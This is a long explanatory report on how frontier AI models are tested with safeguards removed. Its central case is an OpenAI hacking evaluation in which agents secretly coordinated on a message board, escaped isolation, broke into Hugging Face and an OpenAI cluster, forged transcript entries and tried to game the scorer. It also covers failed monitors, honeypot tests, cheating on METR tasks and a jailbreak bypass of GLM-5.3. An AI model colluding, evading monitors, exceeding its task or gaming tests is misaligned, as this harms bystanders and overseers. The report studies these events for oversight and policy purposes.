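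OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that it wanted to estimate the most the models could do, so it had reduced their refusals of hacking requests and switched off the classifiers it uses in its products. The tests ran in an environment meant to keep the models off the internet. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model, never intended for release, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

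OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate copy of a model with its own task, and meant them to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave each other messages, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for around 95% of the agents involved.

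Most of these agents had tasks they probably couldn't complete. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into using the specified flaw. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up. The longer OpenAI let them reason, the more likely they were to find the board and join in.

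OpenAI first said the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the target programs, but they expected the scorer to check their method and fail them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. Besides leading to a real attack, the test could therefore have overstated the models' hacking ability.

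Of 533 agents that were already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was wrong or outside their task, but took part anyway. A few declined, including one that called the others' actions "clearly unethical".

Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator access to parts of its systems. They took passwords and keys, four private code repositories and some other private data. They also used a stranger's account at another company to store files, and broke into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

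The damage was limited largely because the agents were looking for information about a test. A person who wanted to harm Hugging Face or its users could have done much more damage with the same access.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led its staff to the agents, and a day later they connected them to the intrusion.

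OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared software service. They repaired the service, which also wiped the message board, and hacking tests resumed on July 7. By the next day the agents had a new board. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 problem did not realize how significant the agents' communication was. It concedes in hindsight that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

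Much of the detailed account of the agents' behavior comes from Wijk and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them. They noticed that it often sided with the agents it was reviewing, and they can't rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries, because agents had practiced disguising which commands they ran. The false entries they found were small experiments, but more skillful ones would have been harder to spot.

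OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. They also did not examine how its behavior arose in training, or whether OpenAI's usual safeguards would have stopped the attack. Almost all the published evidence on that last question comes from OpenAI.

### Whether the usual safeguards would have prevented it

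On September 1, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards it had in its products at the time "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident". The technical report it had published a week earlier offers three kinds of evidence.

The product classifiers would very likely have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, and Wijk and colleagues think they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so classifiers that prevented the incident would also have blocked the permitted work and made the test impossible.

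OpenAI also reran ExploitGym tasks with its coding product's standing instructions and software. In preliminary experiments, this cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, about seven agents would have joined instead of 700. The real effect is hard to predict because agents recruited each other, and a smaller group would have found fewer recruits. But even a few agents might have got in, since a single agent found the stolen passwords that the others used.

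The third piece of evidence is a reviewing model that checks risky actions before an agent takes them. In the runs OpenAI tested, it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But an alert only helps if somebody acts on it, and in June and early July OpenAI's staff investigated alerts about these agents and let the testing continue or resume. The evidence therefore better supports the technical report's claim that the safeguards "would have detected" the incident than the later claim that they would have prevented it.

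If OpenAI is right, it already had protection that worked and left it out of a test that needed it. It had to leave out some of that protection because it would have lowered the scores, but it could have kept the rest.

| Protection | Effect on a test of hacking ability | Can testers keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Lower the score | No |
| Classifiers that block requests | Lower the score | Yes, if they record problems without blocking |
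| Instructions to stay within the task | Probably little effect on honest attempts | Usually |
| Monitoring, with staff who can stop a run | None unless somebody stops the run | Yes |
| Isolation from the internet and other systems | Little, unless the task needs outside resources | Usually |

In July, OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals, turned off the classifiers and given the models simpler instructions than its products do. Its monitors of model reasoning did not cover these tests. It had kept the isolation, but when that failed, little was left to stop the agents. OpenAI later ran a related test with its safeguards in "observation-only mode", so it is possible to measure an unrestricted model while monitoring it.

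### Tests with an open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The models did not have to break out of the test environment to do this. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, that left the environment connected to the internet. According to Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, the three models involved each responded differently to evidence that the targets were real.

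An OpenAI model made a similar mistake in Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular had told the model it had no internet access and had given it a fictional target. The target's name happened to match that of a real website, and the model broke into the real site instead.

AISI deliberately connected its test to the internet so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also disabled some safety filters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It noticed them three days after the test began and then contained them within about an hour.

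That is 8% of AISI's runs, compared with about one in 47,000 of Anthropic's. The tasks and counting methods differed, so the two figures don't reliably measure how much an open connection adds to the danger. According to Out-Law, AISI's list of possible causes included the disabled safeguards and the lack of explicit limits on what agents could do online. Adding those limits would have taken almost no effort.

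### Whether alignment training should be removed too

Neither model in the Hugging Face attack was a helpful-only version, according to Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI had reduced their refusals of hacking requests but had not deliberately removed the rest of what they had learned about how to behave. The missing safeguards alone therefore don't explain the attack. It is evidence about the models' own tendencies, at least when they face an impossible task, have a long time to work on it and can get encouragement from other agents. The hundredfold effect of the product's instructions and software suggests that those tendencies depend heavily on the setting.

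Alignment training aims to make a model act as its developer and users intend, including by staying within its assigned task. It counts as a mitigation because it lowers risk, so a strict test without mitigations would remove it. That would be a mistake for most tests of ability. Testers remove refusals because a criminal would want to get past them. They don't need to remove the training that keeps a model from attacking the scorer or a bystander, because that training doesn't stop the model from attacking its assigned target. Removing it would make the test more dangerous and probably less accurate, since an agent that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task.

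A model without alignment training would still have habits that it had picked up from rewards for cheating, so removing that training would not reveal what the model was "really" like. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings and cheated in more elaborate ways as the research model's training went on. One agent that was supposed to rebuild a piece of software found a way to copy the hidden original, and the training process rewarded it for the result.

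After the incident, OpenAI designed a test of how its models behave with their alignment training in place.

### The honeypot test

OpenAI set a trap, which security workers call a honeypot, in some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks by hiding a second flag in the systems around the assigned target. Reaching that flag took real effort and required the model to attack something it had no permission to attack.

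In this test, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. The system card gives 55.4% for Sol at the highest reasoning setting, while OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for what appears to be the same test. The gap between the models is large on any of these figures.

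Astra also did better than Sol in other tests of conduct, but by less when the tests were less like the July incident.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the honeypot | 56% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Did something seriously objectionable in simulated programming work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

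*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that this pattern suggests OpenAI fixed the behavior that had embarrassed it but not the underlying problem. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match the honeypot, though it did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. The pattern may also have arisen because the first two tests, which OpenAI designed to provoke bad behavior, left more room for improvement.

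The critique is stronger on whether Astra recognized the test. In at least half of the runs, Astra's reasoning included references to how its work would be graded. OpenAI says this reasoning was largely about whether the task was intentionally impossible, which is different from spotting the trap. Still, a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere.

A result of zero also does not rule out rare failures. If OpenAI had run the test 300 times and seen no attacks, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, 200 of 20,000 agents would attack. OpenAI acknowledges that the test involved only two planted targets and that it does not show Astra would respect every limit in the real world.

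In a simulated hacking test run by AISI, in which the internet appeared to be available by accident, Astra went beyond the task in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might have been more careful with real targets. But AISI notes that other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. For planning tests of an unmitigated model, AISI's result is a better guide than the honeypot, because it shows that whether Astra stays within its task can depend on how explicitly the instructions rule out internet access.

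### Fewer tests or safer ones

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It now requires high-risk tests to run in isolated virtual machines with two independent layers of network controls, so that one failure shouldn't let an agent out. It is also building tools that can stop every run of a particular test at once, and that end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert. A new Astra-class model must pass tests of its conduct before employees can use it.

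Other testers also changed their practices. Anthropic suspended its hacking tests and strengthened its controls (Valverde, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*). Irregular paused the tests involved and began writing a guide to containment. OpenAI promised to review how it and outside testers agree on internet access, reduced safeguards and when to stop a test.

There is a reasonable case for running fewer of these tests. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in one, and each additional run adds less precision. For a model that succeeds about half the time, 400 independent runs give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and 1,600 runs reduce it to about 2.5. Quadrupling the runs therefore halves the error but gives agents four times as many chances to do harm. The danger can grow even faster if the agents find each other. Tasks that no model can solve add little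 to the measurement, and in July they produced most of the trouble.

But cutting back on tests for dangerous abilities would not have removed the hazard. The first message board appeared in May during ordinary training, when an agent couldn't get a file it needed. Another agent tried to break out of its environment that month because it couldn't open the documents for a spreadsheet task. A company that stopped testing would still be running these models but would know less about what they could do. OpenAI also tightened the controls on Astra in August because tests had shown how well it could hack.

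Better containment is therefore the more important change, along with smaller tests, fewer impossible tasks and a way for agents to report that they are stuck. But containment has limits because it relies on software, and Astra has found previously unknown flaws in some of the best-protected software. For a model that capable, the safest test environment has no physical connection to any other network, even if testers must bring in every tool by hand and give up some realism. A company that can't provide such an environment, and already has enough evidence to treat the model as dangerous, has a good reason not to run the test.

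## Who else gets to test, and what companies must report

Much of what the public knows about the attack on Hugging Face comes from outside investigators to whom OpenAI gave access. Most outside testers also depend on a developer's permission. Anyone can test an open-weight model without its refusals. With a closed model, the developer decides who may use a version without mitigations, and everyone else has to test the released product.

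### What the public Fable 5 could reveal

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, several organizations that compare AI models had trouble running their usual tests on it, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the classifiers flagged. Through the API, testers got a refusal unless they chose to send the question on to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's programming tool recorded the switch only in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had measured.

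Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable in two ways and got very different results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Treatment of refused questions | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 answers them | 93.18% | 2nd |
| They count as wrong | 55.56% | 94th |

The difference of 37.62 points is the share of questions that Fable refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so Fable must have refused at least 37.62% of the test. If Fable had tried every question, it could have scored as little as 55.56%, and the upper limit is at least 93.18%, so the range is too wide to be useful. Vals AI's overall index moved by only 0.22 points, so someone who looked only at the index would have missed the problem.

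Leaving out the refused questions doesn't help either, because Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly every question about biology and cybersecurity. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, didn't run its official tests because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's secret questions for 30 days. In August Anthropic loosened the biology classifier, so a tester who repeated the June tests after that could have got a different score from the same weights.

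*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score measured without the classifiers would describe a model the public can't use. That matters to a customer choosing a product, but not to someone measuring the model's risk before mitigations.

With deeper access, testers can give the same questions to the versions with and without safety mitigations, and read the model's reasoning to see whether it tried and failed or held back. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time, but the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

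METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded, partly from other scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Good access didn't give METR a reliable number, but a tester who saw only the final scores might have published the highest one without knowing what was wrong with it.

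### Who receives the unprotected versions

CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Staff from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

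Its British counterpart, AISI, describes itself in the *Incident Report* as a "trusted testing partner", which means that it can switch off developers' hacking classifiers. Specialist firms get unprotected models to test in particular subjects, as SecureBio did in biology. Anthropic also has outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and considers their findings when deciding whether to launch.

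| Tester | Access in 2026 | What it has published |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Models from American developers with reduced or removed safeguards | The number of evaluations, and detailed assessments of Chinese open-weight models |
| AISI | Models including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with hacking classifiers off | Results of hacking tests, and an account of its own July incident |
| METR | Railfree GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning, and internal models from four companies | Summaries of its evaluations and a report on risks inside AI companies |
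| SecureBio | Railfree GPT-5.6 Sol and "bio-railfree" Astra | Scores and refusal rates on biology tests |

METR's agreement with OpenAI shows how much control a developer can keep over what outside testers publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR wrote. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and it understood that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

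Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version. The report concerns agents that might deliberately cause harm inside an AI company, so it doesn't show how much those models would help someone make a weapon.

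A developer can also withdraw access, or a government can press it to do so. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI before the model's launch on September 1. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. OpenAI had let AISI test Astra that week or shortly before.

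The reason became clearer later that month, when *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first.

On October 12, the UK government announced that AISI would keep its early access. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said he was "very confident" about testing the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). AISI had the staff and experience to do the tests throughout, so a lack of ability did not cause the gap.

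### Access after an incident

Testers can use a version of a model without safety mitigations to learn what it can do on request. After an incident, investigators also want to know why the model did something nobody asked for, which requires a different kind of access.

METR set out its proposal in July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on, and whether agents tried to deceive people. They would then try to trace the behavior to particular parts of training.

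To do this, they would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggests retraining a model without some of the data to see whether the behavior disappears. A full investigation could take months.

Wijk and colleagues got only part of this for the inquiry that followed in August, because they couldn't run the research model or investigate how its behavior arose in training. METR (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions from the published account, apart from what the account notes. That is reassuring about the text, but it can't cover material the investigators never saw. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted any information for the inquiry.

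Public records would not supply the missing information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* explains that existing incident reports rely largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive but useful evidence such as an agent's reasoning or browser history. METR's Frontier Risk Report describes 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and METR could compile it only because companies shared records they normally keep private.

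### What the companies disclose

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues argued for paired testing and surveyed what companies published. They found OpenAI's reporting the best because its o1 report compared versions before and after mitigation, with figures and descriptions of the tests. Anthropic reported whether a "low-refusal" version had passed its thresholds but gave no results for the finished model.

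Google had tested only the finished Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities. It noted that the model refused more often than earlier ones, without saying how often. Meta published only one sentence about its weapons tests on Llama 3.1, which reported no "meaningful uplift" and didn't make clear which version Meta had tested. Alibaba had briefly checked how often its Qwen-2 model complied with harmful requests, and the report on DeepSeek-V3 contained no safety tests. Bowen and colleagues found that government institutes and nonprofits also mostly tested finished products, so they weren't filling the gaps.

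Reporting has improved since then, though unevenly.

Anthropic now publishes far more about its models without protections. Its reports on the Mythos models include expert trials with a helpful-only version, hacking tests with safeguards off, and separate tests of refusals and classifiers. In the report on Mythos 5, Anthropic says the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Few companies have described the baseline risk of their own product so directly. The main omission is how often the helpful-only version still refused requests.

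OpenAI published raw and refusal-adjusted scores for Astra on its main biology tests, and results from a helpful-only version on four others. It also published refusal rates and a summary of its safeguards report. But it didn't publish helpful-only scores for the tacit-knowledge test, where refusals determined whether Astra passed.

**Google** now publishes separate reports on whether a model reaches the thresholds in its safety framework, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. These reports give Google's verdict on each kind of ability, which the Gemini 1.5 report did not. **Meta** has given METR access to an internal model, a clear advance on its one sentence about Llama. However, METR studied agents inside the company rather than weapons.

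xAI, which the survey left out, published a report on Grok 4 in August 2025. The report gave scores for knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking separately from figures on refusals and input filters, so readers can see roughly how much the company was relying on each protection. However, the knowledge tests were mostly multiple-choice and provide little evidence of how much practical help the model could give.

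In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek rated the safety of its R1 model as moderate without an external filtering system and considerably better with one. The comparison measures how often R1 gives unsafe answers, not how useful those answers would be to an attacker. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, published no test results of this kind for GLM-5.2.

These reports are still hard to compare because the companies use different names for unprotected versions of their models, different tests and different ways of counting refusals. A reader can tell that Anthropic and OpenAI measure dangerous abilities in more depth than they did in early 2025, but not which company's protections reduce the risk most.

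### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for the most capable general-purpose models and leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, but signing and following it gives a company a straightforward way to show that it complies with the Act, which companies that don't sign must show some other way.

The Code's second draft, from December 2024, told companies to compare a model's risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations", as Bowen and colleagues noted. It also called for separate tests of capability and propensity.

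The final version, from July 2025, still requires a comparison. In its Model Report to the EU's AI Office, a company must compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk with the model "fully elicited". This wording is stricter in one way, since a company that removed the refusals but used poor tools or short time limits wouldn't have fully elicited the model. But it is easier to misread than the draft's "without" mitigations.

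The Code covers elicitation in more detail than either of the state laws below. It requires testers to try to avoid underestimating the model's capabilities, including when the model is sandbagging, and to match the effort that likely attackers could make. If criminals could fine-tune a model, that is a reason for testers to fine-tune it too.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions: the model is similar in safety to one that has already gone through the process, or the company has looked properly and found nobody qualified. After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to several versions of the model, including the one with "the fewest safety mitigations", such as a helpful-only model if it has one. This is the closest thing in law to a right to test the unprotected model, but the company still chooses who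 qualifies.

The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Code's coverage is incomplete because Meta declined to sign it when it came out and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers send the Model Report to the AI Office, but the public may get no more than a summary.

### What California and New York ask for

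California's governor vetoed a bill called SB 1047 in 2024. Bowen and colleagues point out that even that bill would not have explicitly required companies to disclose test results from both before and after mitigation. Its successor, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026. Most of its requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

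Those companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities, apply mitigations and use outside assessors. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company could meet the last requirement by disclosing that no outsider took part. The law doesn't specify which version of the model to test.

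New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027 and differs from California's mainly in enforcement. Companies must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California usually allows, and a new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee them.

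| | EU Code of Practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with and without mitigations | Companies must compare them | No explicit duty | No explicit duty |
| Standard for elicitation | Detailed | None | None |
| Outside testers | Required, with exceptions | Companies disclose their role | Similar to California |
| Status in December 2026 | In force and enforceable | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 |

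So a company could obey both state laws without publishing a score from an unprotected model. The laws may still affect what companies do. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's law and the EU Code, describes outside testing of its models with and without harmlessness training. OpenAI's equivalent also covers outside experts. These documents don't show whether either company would have done less without the law, but regulators can check whether each company does what it promised in writing.

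### Secrets, leaks and costs

Companies object that detailed reports would reveal trade secrets, such as how they train a model or get the best performance from it. METR has some sympathy with this objection and thinks developers should be able to share technical details with a tester in confidence. It also thinks it is "very reasonable" for developers to check a tester's text for accidental disclosures.

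When companies can't publish their full methods and results, the usual alternative is to report them confidentially. Bowen and colleagues want companies to give them to approved government bodies, and the EU's Model Reports work in much the same way. California lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the originals for five years. Companies can also share confidential material with private reviewers. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, after reading an unredacted copy.

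Developers can use confidentiality agreements to hide bad news as well as protect secrets. A tester can leave out the name of a training method and still warn that a model is dangerous. But if the developer can also veto the warning, the public learns very little from the tester's silence. An agreement could let the developer block only specific secrets and guarantee the tester's right to publish its conclusion. METR had an informal understanding of this kind with OpenAI, but its contract didn't guarantee that right.

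A report that listed the questions a model answered best, or the steps where it helped most, could guide an attacker. As a minimum, Bowen and colleagues suggest threshold-only reporting, in which the company discloses whether the model passed a fixed level on each test but withholds the questions, answers and perhaps the score.

Threshold-only reporting protects the content well, but a verdict alone can mislead. A "passed" or "failed" would not have shown that Astra's result on the tacit-knowledge test depended on how OpenAI counted refusals, and OpenAI's verdict on gpt-oss was hard to interpret without its criteria. For this kind of reporting to work, a company also has to publish the threshold, the version it tested and how often that version refused, none of which would help anyone make a weapon.

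Sharing the models themselves carries more risk than publishing numbers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March thieves stole a key it used for publicly available models and ran up about $600,000 worth of use over three weeks. METR didn't notice sooner because it was used to heavy traffic from its own tests. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to the most advanced models probed its systems for weaknesses. At the time, METR had accidentally left some output from restricted models accessible to anyone who found a particular bug, though it believes the attackers never found the bug.

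METR also holds keys to models without their usual safeguards. It keeps these keys behind stricter barriers and has seen no sign that anyone reached them. But each additional tester gives attackers another target. If ten organizations each had an independent 2% chance per year of losing such a key, there would be about an 18% chance per year that at least one of them did. A stolen key is less serious than stolen weights because the developer can cancel it, but the thief can do a lot of harm before anyone notices.

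Testing at the developer's offices reduces this danger, as do keys that expire quickly, limits on use and monitoring by both sides. Testing on site also gives the developer more control over what testers see. For a model as capable at hacking as Astra, that drawback seems worth accepting, provided the testers can choose their own tests and publish their conclusions. A few well-secured testers are probably better than many loosely secured ones, but having fewer makes it more important that the developer doesn't choose them all.

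The last objection is that expert trials, secure testing and outside reviews cost money that a small developer may not have. METR alone raised about $71 million in commitments in six months for its work on evaluations, monitoring and incidents. California's revenue limit spares small companies most of the burden, and the EU Code lets them ask the AI Office for help.

But a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A company with modest sales can publish the weights of a very capable model, and that model's baseline then matters more than that of a larger company's closed model. Small developers could start with cheap tests and pay for harder ones only if the results come near a threshold. Public institutes could do the rest, as CAISI and AISI did when they assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability before Moonshot's planned release of the weights. Once the weights are public,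 the institutes can test the model without the developer's permission, but their findings can no longer stop the release.

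## What the public and its institutions gain from knowing

Even when test results come too late to stop a release, other people can use them to prepare. A hospital or a bank can fix its own software if it knows what attackers will soon be able to do. Tests of a closed model without its safety mitigations give some of that warning, because an open-weight model with similar abilities often follows within months, and anyone can remove its refusals. Tests of the finished product would give much less warning, because refusals would hide the model's hacking ability.

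### How long the warning lasts

To estimate how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones, researchers find the earliest closed model that scored about as well and count the months between the two releases. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open models from most of 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

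The research group Epoch AI instead merges many tests into one scale. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied this method to hacking in October 2026, using the newer GLM-5.3. For general ability, Epoch AI found that open models have been four months behind on average since January. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

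| What the tests cover | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | 4–5 months | AISI |
| Long simulated network attacks | Nearly 7 months | AISI |
| Many hacking tests combined | 6–7 months | Barry |
| General ability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Various abilities, public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Various abilities, private questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

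The longer delay on private tests may mean that some developers of open models trained them on material resembling the public tests. If so, the private tests are the better guide and defenders have more time than the other figures suggest. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did little to draw out their best performance.

All these estimates show how long ago closed models reached the level that an open model has just reached, and the next delay could be longer or shorter. AISI also warns against applying its figures to anything other than hacking, so they don't show how long an open model would take to match Mythos 5.1 in biology.

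### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. AISI cautioned when it published its estimate in July that open models might not repeat this jump in capability.

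Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it for Anthropic and concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it, too, was good at building complete attacks without help. Vonk (2026) reports their figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. On ExploitBench, the test built from flaws in Chrome, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks based on other open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had both scored zero.

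The gap between 50 and 56 is small enough to be chance, so the delay for this skill was about four to five months, from April 7 to August. Barry's longer estimate, counted from GLM-5.3's release, would put the model level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore have caught up at building browser attacks but still be behind at hacking in general.

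GLM-5.3's safeguards offer little protection. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them with simple techniques 64–100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so its opinion of the model needs some outside support. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model also succeeded at multistage attacks in Irregular's tests.

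The cost of using AI to attack software wouldn't stop many criminals. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. For every version, it built an attack that could read a visitor's files as soon as a web page loaded.

A rise in attacks using cheap open models would fit the early-warning argument but wouldn't prove it, because attackers may use them for jobs that older models could already do. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a June demonstration in which a security executive used a Claude model weaker than Mythos to take over a machine with ransomware. New kinds of attack that no open model could have carried out before GLM-5.3 would be better evidence. The distinction also matters to defenders, because ordinary security practice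 deals with a larger number of familiar attacks, but new kinds may require defenders to find and fix flaws much faster.

### Project Glasswing's head start

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the market and gave it to defenders through a program called Project Glasswing. The project began with 12 American technology and financial firms, then added about 40 software companies. By Fasano and colleagues' count, the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

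That head start helps only where someone wrote a fix and users installed it. Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* points out that large organizations often update on fixed schedules or after quarterly reviews, while attackers may exploit a flaw in the week it becomes public. Suppose a Glasswing partner found a flaw in June and released a fix in July. A hospital that next updated its systems in October would have been exposed for at least a month after GLM-5.3 came out.

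*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a forum post, predicts that defenders will eventually have the advantage over attackers, because AI can search code much more thoroughly than people can. It also predicts that 2026 and 2027 will be difficult, because organizations are slow to install fixes. A warning of four or five months may be too short for them unless they also change how they update.

### Whether the leap was real

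Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos’ cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding a flaw and building an attack that exploits it as separate skills.

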